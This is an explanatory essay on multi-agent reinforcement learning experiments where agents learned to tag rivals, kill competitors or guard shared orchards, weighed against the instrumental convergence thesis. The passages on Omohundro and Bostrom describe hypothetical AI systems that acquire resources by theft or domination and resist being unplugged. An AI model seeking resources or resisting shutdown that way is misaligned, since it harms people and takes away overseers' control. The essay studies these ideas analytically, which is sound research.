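# Emergent resource competition and denial in multi-agent reinforcement learning

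## The question and the terms it uses

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. In some of its best-known experiments, agents learned to fight over food, keep others out of a common resource or lock tools away, though none of these acts was directly rewarded. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders were rewarded for staying out of the seekers' sight but not for touching objects. After many millions of rounds, the hiders dragged ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there so the seekers couldn't use them to climb into the hiders' shelter.

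It is unclear whether the hiders learned a general habit of gathering useful things and keeping them from others, which agents trained for almost any purpose would acquire, or whether they learned to do this because their particular game, with its lockable ramps and opponents on the far side of a wall, rewarded it. The same question applies to every case from the apple-gathering games of 2017 to the language-model simulations of 2026. It matters outside games because writers on AI safety have argued since 2007 that the habit is general and that far more capable systems will have it too.

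Simulated creatures competed for resources long before anyone trained them with rewards. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, small computer programs copied themselves inside a shared memory and competed for processor time. Some evolved into parasites that ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Larry Yaeger's Polyworld (1994) put creatures with small neural networks into a flat world where they ate, mated and fought. In Sugarscape, from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), agents roamed a grid looking for sugar, which they burned to stay alive. In one variant, they could kill members of another tribe and take some of their stock, but Epstein and Axtell wrote that rule, so its use is little evidence of what agents discover. In Tierra and Polyworld the behaviour did evolve, but programs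 and creatures that failed to get resources died out, so competition for resources was built into the design. None of these worlds could show how an agent treats others while pursuing a goal with no obvious connection to resources.

### How the agents learn

In this field, an agent is a program that receives observations and picks an action at each step. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. The reward function gives the agent a number at each step, such as 1 for eating an apple and 0 otherwise. Training typically starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent plays without being shown correct moves, and the learning algorithm makes actions slightly more likely if they led to more reward than expected and slightly less likely if they led to less.

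"More reward" means more over time. The quantity that training pushes up is a weighted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ near 1 the agent is far-sighted; with γ near 0 it acts almost entirely for the present step.

The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent learns to attack a rival. Several of the games include a time-out beam, which removes a hit player for a fixed number of steps. In a hypothetical case, an agent can either eat an apple now or fire the beam at a rival, which would let it eat three extra apples later, at steps 5, 6 and 7. At γ = 0.99, those three apples are worth about 2.82 apples now, so firing is the better choice. At γ = 0.5, they are worth only about 0.05, so eating is better. The two choices are about equal near γ = 0.83. An agent with a high γ would therefore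 learn to fire in this situation, even though it is rewarded only for eating apples.

With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) gives a standard definition, in which the game has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a transition function, and a discount factor. The transition function takes the current state and every agent's action and returns the probabilities of the next state. When agents see only part of the world, as the hiders and seekers do, the definition adds an observation function for what each agent sees.

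Games are classified by their rewards. In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. Hostility in an experiment needs no special explanation if the game is two-player and zero-sum, because an agent gains a point whenever its opponent loses one. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can sometimes do just as well, or better, by leaving the other alone. Even agents with a common reward may compete over a shared resource, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

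A resource is rival when one agent's use makes it unavailable to another. An apple is rival because eating it leaves none for others, unlike a view of the orchard, which many agents can share. Denial means keeping another agent from a resource or tool by removing the agent, guarding the place or locking the object. Gathering a rival resource leaves less for everyone else, but it is not denial in this sense, so evidence of gathering alone does not show denial. Denial is a separate act that usually takes time and yields no apples by itself.

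Many of the experiments use self-play, in which agents train against copies or past versions of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating the other players as part of the environment is exact only while their policies stay fixed, and fails when everyone is learning at once. An action can then become worthwhile, or stop being worthwhile, because of what the others have learned. For example, locking a ramp gains a hider little until the seekers have learned to use it to climb.

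### Why almost any goal might lead to resources

The argument that such behaviour is general depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of instrumental goals. They would try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and guard them against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

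Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Computing power would improve its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors. He argues that the robot therefore has reason to break into computers and rob banks, and to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. The argument does not depend on the goal being chess. In a talk on the original paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and said that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

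The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes that the second claim follows from the first. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

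Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to use many resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can spend further resources repeatedly checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue if it gives up nothing by using the resources and has nothing better to do. The argument depends heavily on those conditions. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to get resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

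Other agents can get in an agent's way, like the person reaching for the chess robot's plug, and they hold resources it could use. Omohundro covers both. He writes that getting to resources early brings a first-mover advantage "in preventing others from using them", and that when others already have resources, a system will be motivated to take them through trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. This is the most direct statement of denial in the early literature. The agent acts without malice, but its goals contain no term that penalizes harm to others.

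Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the reasoning into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent spends resources to act in a region and may get resources back, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. An agent that does not care about one region may still have reason to act there if it can find what they call a cheap lunch, a course of action that returns the resources it uses and produces new ones as well. They prove that adding a compatible cheap lunch never leaves such an agent worse off, and the extra resources may help it elsewhere. An agent's indifference to a region therefore does not protect whoever lives there. The model also implies that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking the resources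 by force or other means.

But only one agent makes choices in that model. The others are part of the state of some region, and none of them learns to retaliate. Bostrom acknowledged the same gap in his own thesis. He wrote that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources, and that uncertainty about powerful rivals complicates the instrumental reasons in ways that are not fully understood. The design of self-play nearly guarantees opponents of roughly equal skill, so the experiments cover the situation in which Bostrom's version of the thesis is least definite.

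### Two meanings of "not rewarded"

Descriptions of these experiments often stress that nobody rewarded the behaviour. This can mean that the reward function has no term for the act, or that the act doesn't affect how much reward the agent ends up with. An act with no term of its own can still affect reward. For example, a chess program that scores only for winning gets nothing for capturing a queen, but the capture helps it win. An act is indirectly rewarded if it has no term of its own in the reward function but increases later reward.

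In the training experiments, the reward has no term for acts of denial, but each act still adds to the total reward that training increases, a few steps later, by limiting what the other player can do. A player in the apple game who removes a rival has the remaining apples to itself for a while. Players who keep others out of a shared orchard eat what the others would have eaten. A hider who locks a ramp stays out of sight for longer, which is what hiders score for.

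If the acts had made no difference to reward, training would not have steadily pushed the agents towards them, and it would have pushed against them if they used up time. Denial that persisted under those conditions would be much stranger. It would still be possible in principle, because an agent can come to value a means for its own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that had learned to open chests with keys and that, in surroundings full of keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The example is also a reason not to equate an agent's final goal with its reward function. The reward function shapes the policy during training, but watching the agent in its training game cannot establish what the policy will pursue in a new environment.

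### Two explanations and what they predict

Default convergence is the claim that trained agents with most final goals will come to acquire resources and deny them to others unless something prevents it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives "most" a meaning by supposing that an agent's final goals are picked at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no set of preferences ruled out. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an instrumentally rational agent with such random goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Someone who believes in default convergence sees the locked ramps as an early and simple instance, because the designers chose an innocuous goal and the agents still learned to deny resources to others.

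The reward-structure explanation is that such behaviour appears only because the rewards and rules of a particular environment make it advantageous. On this account, besides choosing a goal, the designers decided how many apples there would be and how fast they would grow back, included a beam or a lock among the available actions, and attached little or no penalty to using it. It also holds that agents trained under different rules would have learned something else, and that the designers' failure to foresee the result is better evidence about the designers than about agents in general.

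Both sides accept that training strengthens whatever raises reward. They disagree about how often denial raises reward across the goals and environments an agent might have. Both would expect to find a game in which it does, but they would expect different results when an experimenter changes something in that game.

The reward-structure explanation and default convergence make partly different predictions about what happens when food becomes plentiful. If the reward-structure explanation is right, denial should depend closely on the reward it brings and disappear once apples regrow faster than all the players together can eat them, because any step spent on a rival is then wasted. Default convergence also predicts less fighting, since seizing abundant food gains little, but it implies that some acquisitiveness should remain, at least in far-sighted agents that can store what they gather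 or use a surplus. This difference may never appear in a game where agents can only eat apples on the spot.

Changing the final goal is the sharper test, because default convergence is a claim about most goals, not just collecting apples. If it is correct, agents rewarded for reaching a place, arranging objects, or achieving a randomly chosen target should still gather resources and deny them to others in most variants. If the reward structure explains the behavior, gathering and denial should appear in the variants where another agent's access to something lowers one's own score, and there may be few of those. The method of choosing the random goals matters a great deal, because drawing them from a set in which every goal needs the same scarce object would determine the result in advance.

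An experiment can also vary the opponent. If the neighbour has no use for the resource and no way to interfere, denial should stop under the reward-structure explanation, because it uses up steps and gains the agent nothing. Under default convergence, denial could more easily continue, because a neighbour that is harmless now may still hold something useful or become a threat later. An agent that looks far enough ahead might guard against that threat, and it should be more willing to take from a weak opponent than from one that can retaliate.

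## 2017: agents learn to attack rivals when apples are scarce

The earliest well-known case is a 2017 DeepMind paper by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In the experiment, two agents collected apples on a small grid, and each had a beam that could temporarily remove the other from the game. Eating an apple earned a point, and hitting the other player earned nothing. The agents still learned to shoot each other when apples were scarce, but they shot much less when apples were plentiful.

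### The rules of Gathering

Leibo and colleagues named the game Gathering. A player that reaches an apple collects it and gets a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. On each step a player can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. The beam travels straight ahead from the player, and two hits remove the target from the map for a fixed time. Neither player gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only incentive to hit a rival is competition for apples. Each game lasts 1,000 steps.

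Each player learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in what the player sees and outputs one number for each of the eight actions. The number Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total reward the player will get if it takes action a in situation s and then plays as well as it knows how. Training moves the estimate a little after every experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

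Here r is the reward the player has just received, s′ is the situation that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size.

The term γ max Q(s′, a′) lets a shot gain value even though its immediate reward, r, is 0. Suppose a player already collects more apples when its rival is away. The state just after the second hit then has a high estimated value, and the update passes most of that value back to the second shot. From there it passes to the first shot, and then to the turn that brought the rival into line. Each step back loses only 1 per cent at the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues normally used.

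A player also has to hit its rival a few times before it can learn any of this. Both players chose every action at random at the start of training, and one in ten by the end. A player choosing at random among eight actions fires on about one step in eight, so it could get the necessary hits by chance early in training.

The two agents learned independently. Each treated the other as part of its environment, the simplification that Garrido-Merchán warns about, and did not model what the other was learning. Leibo and colleagues accepted this as a form of bounded rationality. They wanted to see what social behaviour a given learning rule produces rather than find the best way to play.

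### Scarcity and the length of removal

The experiment varied how long an apple takes to grow back, which controls how scarce apples are, and how many steps a player spends off the map after being hit twice. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the cost of conflict because a longer removal hurts the victim more. It also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

The measure of aggression was the beam-use rate, which is the number of times a player fires divided by the number of steps when both players are on the map. Steps with only one player on the map are left out because that player has no rival to fire at.

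After 40 million training steps, players trained with scarce apples or long removals were highly aggressive, more so than those trained with plentiful apples or short removals. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed a player's beam use, it nearly always increased it.

At least some of the shooting must have been meant to remove the other player, because agents fired more often when a hit kept their rival away for longer. A player firing only because it was idle would have no reason to do this. Idleness could still explain the effect of scarcity, since the beam-use rate counts misses as well as hits, and a player waiting for an apple to grow back has nothing else to do and has no penalty for firing.

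Agents in Gathering therefore do deny resources to rivals, and they are indirectly rewarded for it. They do not, however, acquire resources instrumentally. The game rewards them directly for collecting apples, so no theory of convergent instrumental goals is needed to explain why they do it. Only the shooting is a means to something else. An agent that gathered apples to reach some unrelated goal would be closer to Omohundro's chess robot, but no agent in this game does that.

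### An illustration of when an attack pays

A much simpler model shows why both settings should matter. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the experiment. Suppose apples arrive at a rate of F per step and a player can pick at most c per step. Two peaceful players split the supply, so each picks min(c, F/2), meaning whichever of the two amounts is smaller. A player on its own picks min(c, F). For every step the rival is away, the remaining player gains

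min(c, F) − min(c, F/2).

Suppose c is 0.2, or one apple every five steps. The attacker spends 10 steps finding and hitting the rival and picks no apples in that time. The rival then stays away for either 25 or 100 steps.

| Apples arriving per step (F) | Gain per step while the rival is away | Apples given up while aiming | Net gain, 25-step removal | Net gain, 100-step removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
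| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.75 | +4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | +1.5 | +9 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.25 | +3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | −2 | −2 |

When an attack removes the rival for 25 steps, it increases the attacker's reward at F = 0.1 but slightly reduces it at F = 0.3. Removing the rival for 100 steps increases the reward at F = 0.3 as well. At F = 0.4, each player already picks apples as fast as it can with its rival present, so removing the rival for any length of time doesn't help.

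If aiming takes k steps and removal lasts T steps, attacking yields more apples than peaceful picking only when T is greater than k and F is below 2cT/(T + k). The limit on F is about 0.29 for the 25-step removal and 0.36 for the 100-step removal, and it stays below 0.4 however long the removal lasts. In this model, the benefit of attacking does not rise steadily as apples become scarcer. The net gain in apples is larger at F = 0.2 than at 0.1, because there are more apples to take. As a proportion of what a peaceful player would have picked over the same 35 steps, the gain is about 43 per cent in both cases.

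The table leaves out discounting, which makes the exchange less attractive to a short-sighted player. At F = 0.1 with a 25-step removal, the net gain of 0.75 apples shrinks to about 0.53 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and becomes a loss of about 0.16 when γ is 0.9. The net gain is zero near γ = 0.945.

It also leaves out retaliation. If a failed attack leads to the attacker being removed for 25 steps instead, the attacker loses 1.75 apples at F = 0.1, and attacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 70 per cent of the time. This assumes that the rival would otherwise have stayed peaceful. If the rival is going to shoot anyway, holding fire is also risky, which changes the comparison.

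### Changing the players

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents while continuing to vary how scarce the apples were. Agents with a higher discount factor became aggressive more readily, probably because tagging brings only a delayed reward, they write. But when apples were very plentiful, even the far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. Apples then grew back faster than one agent could collect them, as in the last row of the table.

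Storing more experience had the opposite effect, making players less aggressive. A deep Q-network learns from a constantly refreshed store of recent experiences, and Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1,000,000. They suggest that more experience of the other player helps with dodging more than with aiming, so attacks succeed less often. In the illustration, this lower chance of success means the attack is no longer worth the time.

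Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, an account for general readers, that players with larger networks were more aggressive however scarce the apples were. They attribute this to the greater skill that attacking requires. A player can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track a moving target and line up two shots.

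This last result can support either side. Leibo and colleagues expect cooperation to be the easier-to-learn "default" in situations like Gathering, in the sense that a weak learner finds it first. Default convergence is a claim about where capable agents end up, so a default of this kind doesn't contradict it. Its defenders can point out that the more capable learners in this game fought more. In their view, small networks left each other alone because they were too limited to exploit an opportunity that was always there.

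The attacks go away when apples are plentiful, which fits the reward-structure explanation because attacking no longer increases an agent's reward. This is only weak evidence against default convergence, though, because players in Gathering can't store or use a surplus.

### Why both players can end up worse off

The players' interests in Gathering partly agree, because two peaceful players may both do better than two aggressive ones. To find out how often this was so, Leibo and colleagues borrowed from the theory of social dilemmas, which starts from games with a single move. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and four letters stand for what a player can get:

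- R, the reward when both cooperate
- P, the punishment when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a player who defects
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a player who cooperates

The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. 2R > T + S means that two players do better by both cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, because exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one, and P > S fear, because defecting is the better reply to a defector.

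In the paper's example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, R is 3, P is 1, S is 0 and T is 4, so players have both greed and fear as motives to defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. In Chicken the only motive is greed, because T is still 4 but mutual defection gives each player 0, less than the 1 a player gets by cooperating with a defector. Stag Hunt has only fear, since mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and exploiting a cooperator gives 3. A player who trusted the other to cooperate would have no reason to defect.

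Leibo and colleagues apply the terms "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies rather than single moves, because a player who fires once by accident in a 1,000-step game is not pursuing an aggressive strategy. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose average long-term payoffs from some starting state satisfy the inequalities above. They sort policies into these sets using cutoffs on a measure such as the beam-use rate. Because aggression comes in degrees, policies that fall in between may belong to neither set.

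Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs from matches between trained players. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals served as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals served as defectors. The researchers drew players from these two groups, had them play a full game against each other and recorded how many apples each collected. They repeated this for every combination of cooperator and defector until the averages settled, which gave values for R, P, S and T. They call the resulting table an empirical payoff matrix and estimated one for each combination of apple regrowth time and removal time.

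Some of the combinations were not social dilemmas, and most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed condition held because a player could remove the other and take every apple. The fear condition held because two aggressive players tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

In these versions of the game, attacking gets a player more apples given what the other player is doing, but two aggressive players each end up with fewer than they would if both could commit to peace. This complicates any description of the behaviour as successful resource acquisition, even though each player has learned to increase its own apple count.

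The conclusions the matrices support depend on which policies served as cooperators. The cooperators were trained in settings where attacking seldom helped, so they had little chance to learn how to respond to an attack. A policy that collects apples peacefully and shoots only when shot at might do well against both cooperators and defectors. The matrices compare only two kinds of trained player, so they leave out this policy and many other ways of playing.

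### Wolfpack, where larger networks cooperate more

The same work includes a second game, Wolfpack, in which two players are wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are in range. The premise is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it.

Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the group bonus and the distance within which a wolf counts as present, and measured the average number of wolves present at a capture. Larger bonuses and larger distances produced more joint captures. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other to arrive before touching it. The empirical payoff matrices included examples of Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

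The discount factor and the amount of stored experience affected the wolves as they had the apple gatherers. A higher discount factor made wolves more likely to hunt alone, and a larger store of experience made them less likely to. But network size had the opposite effect from the one it had on the gatherers, and wolves with larger networks cooperated more. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder to learn than hunting alone because a wolf has to take account of where its partner is.

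The extra capacity seems to have helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was harder to carry out, which was shooting a rival in Gathering and hunting with a partner in Wolfpack. The Gathering result is therefore not evidence that more capable learners become more hostile in general.

Wolfpack is a weaker test of default convergence than of that broader claim about capability. The wolves are not competing for the prey, since a second wolf at the capture adds to the first wolf's reward, so neither has a reason to keep the other away. Someone who expects capable agents to deny resources to competitors would still expect these agents to cooperate, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also implies. This depends heavily on the reward rule, because a nearby partner would be a competitor if the first wolf to touch the prey took the whole reward.

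### Larger crowds and less certain rewards

Other researchers kept using Gathering and games like it, usually with small changes to the rules. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), players hit twice are removed from the map for 20 steps. Removal lasts 25 steps in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the players' policies. Tagging also carries no direct reward or penalty in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), where players use the beam in a shared orchard they can exhaust, or in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), an apple game for five agents.

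In December 2017, Zheng, Yang and colleagues presented *MAgent*, a platform that can run up to a million agents on a single server. One of its three example games, also called gathering, puts a large number of agents, rather than two, on a map with limited food and lets them attack and kill each other. After training, the agents rushed to the food at first, but when two came close together they tried to kill each other. Zheng and colleagues describe the agents' choice as one between eating directly and killing others to monopolize the food.

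The MAgent gathering result looks like the DeepMind result on a larger scale, but the evidence is weaker. The two-page paper describes the behaviour without counting the kills or testing whether they become rarer when there is more food. It also gives no reward values for gathering, which is a serious gap because MAgent lets a designer attach a reward to any event, including an attack. The only rule printed in the conference version, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2018), *MAgent*, rewards attacks in another example game, where a predator gains 1 and its prey loses 1 at every attack. A similar rule in the gathering game would be enough to explain the killing.

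The later code suggests that agents were not rewarded for killing each other. The original repository, geek-ai's *MAgent*, now links to a successor maintained by the Farama Foundation, an organisation that looks after reinforcement-learning software. According to Farama Foundation's *Gather*, an agent gets 5 for eating a piece of food and 0.5 for each attack on food, which it must attack five times before eating. It loses 0.1 for any attack, 1 for dying and 0.01 on every step. No reward is listed for killing another agent, though the platform offers one as a separate setting, according to Farama Foundation's *Config*. The small penalty for attacking is meant to discourage agents from attacking empty squares.

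With these values, killing is at most indirectly rewarded, as tagging is in Gathering. The penalty is also very small compared with the value of food. Killing a neighbour takes one attack, with a penalty of 0.1, while a piece of food brings in about 7 points after accounting for the five attacks on it. A kill therefore makes up for its penalty if it gains the killer even a seventieth of a piece of food. However, the 2017 demonstration may have used different values, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment explicitly reported to give no reward for tagging.

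Even with the documented rewards, agents may kill for reasons other than monopolizing food. One attack kills, so an agent next to another could immediately lose 1 point and all the food it would have eaten later. Striking first removes that danger whether or not any food is left. In the vocabulary of social dilemmas, this motive would be fear, whereas Zheng and colleagues' account emphasizes greed. The learned policy may also partly confuse other agents with food, since agents eat by attacking and a network that has learned to attack whatever is next to it might attack a neighbour too. An experimenter could separate these explanations by making agents harder to kill, or by giving them a different action for eating.

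In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported survival numbers for a version of the game. They placed 160 pieces of food in the middle of an adapted MAgent map and trained a single policy that every agent used. With 230 agents, 227 survived on average, and the agents gathered food without killing each other. With 630 agents and the same amount of food, 490 survived. No food was left at the end in either case. Deaths rose from about 1 per cent of the population to 22 per cent as the food per agent fell from 0.7 pieces to 0.25, which is the direction the Gathering result would suggest.

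But Khan and colleagues' main text mentions both a reward and a small penalty for killing in this version, and their appendix specifies that an agent loses 0.1 for attacking another agent but gains 1 if it attacks as part of a group. The agents' behaviour fits this rule closely. Those near the food rushed in to eat, while those further away, with no food in range, formed groups and attacked others. An agent with nothing to eat could still earn points by joining an attack, so the higher death toll may be due more to the group bonus than to any attempt to keep others from the food.

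## 2017: agents keep others out of a shared orchard

In Gathering, eaten apples always grow back, so a greedy player can leave its rival with fewer apples but can't destroy the supply. Later in 2017, several of the same DeepMind researchers trained agents in a game where the supply can run out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat and colleagues, describes twelve agents in an orchard where a patch stops growing apples for good once all of its apples are eaten. The agents learned to harvest and depleted the orchard. Harvests later recovered because the agents began shooting one another.

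Economists call such an orchard a common-pool resource, like a fishery or a shared pasture. It is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Someone who picks an apple gains all of it but bears only a share of the damage to later harvests, so theory predicts that self-interested users will take too much. This is known as the tragedy of the commons. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that one user can't prevent it by holding back, because the effect is too small. Human communities often escape the tragedy by talking and making rules. Perolat and colleagues wanted to know how agents that can learn only by trial and error would behave.

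### The rules of the commons game

A player gets 1 point for each apple it eats. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares of the empty spot.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

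A bare patch stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. In a plus-shaped patch of five spots, each spot lies within two squares of all the others. With three apples left, the two empty spots together produce a new apple about every 10 steps. If an agent eats one more, the three empty spots together produce one only about every 33 steps.

Each player also has a time-out beam, five squares wide. One hit removes the target for 25 steps, whereas Gathering required two hits. Neither player gains or loses points from a hit, though the shooter gives up time it could have spent picking. Apart from the beam, the game resembles laboratory experiments in which people could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues argue that the beam is more realistic than a fine because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores. A reviewer of the paper was unconvinced and thought the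 two tools simply model different incentives.

The choice of tool strongly affects what agents can learn. A fined player stays in the orchard and keeps picking, so giving up reward to fine it is worthwhile only if it then changes its behaviour. The beam removes the victim, which leaves more apples for the shooter straight away, even if the victim learns nothing.

The players were independent deep Q-networks, as in Gathering, normally with a discount factor of 0.99.

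### Measuring a group

A single player's score is a poor guide to the state of the orchard, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group. Here N is the number of players, T is the number of steps in a game, and Rⁱ is player i's total reward.

- Efficiency is (R¹ + … + Rᴺ) / T, the number of apples the group eats per step.
- Equality is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ), or one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if everyone eats the same number of apples and 1/12 if one player out of twelve eats them all.
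- Sustainability is the average step at which players eat their apples. Steady eating through a 1,000-step game gives about 500, and steady eating that empties the orchard by step 500 gives about 250.
- Peace is the average number of players on the map, meaning those not in a time-out.

### Three phases of training

Apples stay plentiful for roughly the first 900 games. The players begin by moving at random and eating whatever they come across, and the group's efficiency is already close to its peak. Over time they learn to head for the denser patches and give up tagging because, according to Perolat and colleagues, they detect no benefit from it.

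Some of that early decline comes from the training method. As in Gathering, players make fewer random moves as training goes on, so tagging would become rarer even if they had learned nothing about it. But players that had found tagging useful would have kept doing it, so the decline does show that tagging wasn't yet very useful.

The orchard collapses from about game 900, because the twelve players have become so good at picking apples that the patches have no time to recover. At the worst point, the last apple is gone by about step 500 of the game. The group then collects less than half as many apples per game as it did when everyone moved at random.

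Recovery begins around game 1,500. The players learn that when very few apples are left, tagging a rival saves the apples it would have eaten. They then gradually begin to tag when more apples are left. Peace declines steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rise until they slightly exceed their pre-collapse levels.

It is less clear how reliably this happens. The reviewer asked how many runs the curves average over, and the published caption gives no number. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, but in a single run. They also tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a learning algorithm that has since become more common. With the same reward for apples, the PPO players over-harvested and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under a range of settings.

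Caftory and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the algorithms learn from different data. PPO uses only recent games, so once greedy players strip the orchard in every game, it has few examples of anything better to learn from, while a Q-network can still learn from older games it has stored. If they are right, the rewards and rules alone don't determine the outcome, which counts against a strict version of the reward-structure explanation. It also counts somewhat against default convergence, since a tendency shared by most trained agents should persist when the algorithm changes. However, Caftory and colleagues describe how the PPO players harvested but not how often they tagged, so denial may have spread under both algorithms.

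### Why fighting raised the yield

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the smaller number of players in the orchard. They define peace as the average number of players on the map, so lower peace means fewer players. A full game contains 12,000 player-steps, and each hit removes 25 of them, so about 160 hits would reduce the average from twelve players to eight. With fewer players harvesting at once, the patches have time to regrow, and the remaining players can pick freely without killing them.

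A control run supports this. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and trained the players again, final sustainability was considerably lower, and the players frequently emptied the orchard before the game ended. The beam made a difference, but the comparison doesn't show how. Tagging could help just by reducing the number of players harvesting at once, or it could keep others out of particular patches, giving the players who harvest there a reason not to strip them. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by removing players at random, as often as the beam does, and checking whether the orchard recovers equally well.

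A player can also gain a lot by removing its rival in the later two-player version in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026). Two players who never tag and sometimes wait for apples to regrow average about 0.3 points per step each. If both tag and strip the orchard, they average about 0.06. If one tags and harvests while the other holds back, the first gets about 0.9 and the other falls just below zero because of a small time penalty.

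The paper treats these payoffs as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't meet the full definition that Leibo and colleagues used for Gathering. That definition requires 2R > T + S, and here 2R is 0.6 while T + S is 0.89. The pair collects more in total when one agent is absent, so both would do better by taking turns harvesting alone than by sharing the orchard peacefully. Trained agents don't seem to learn to do this. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) write that they have never seen agents spontaneously learn to take turns harvesting. Their paper, *Melting Pot 2.0*, presents a large collection of test games that includes descendants of the commons game.

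### Territories and walls

A player with an orchard to itself has good reason to look after it. Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. Rivals make it risky to wait for apples to regrow. As an illustration that ignores the end of the game, suppose the plus-shaped patch is down to its last apple and the discount factor is 0.99. A player sure of keeping the patch would do best to let it recover to three apples and then eat each new one as it appears. This is worth nearly six apples now, compared with one for eating the last apple. But if rivals strip the patch more often than about once every 35 steps, the player should eat the last apple immediately. A player that can tag every visitor on arrival can let the patch recover.

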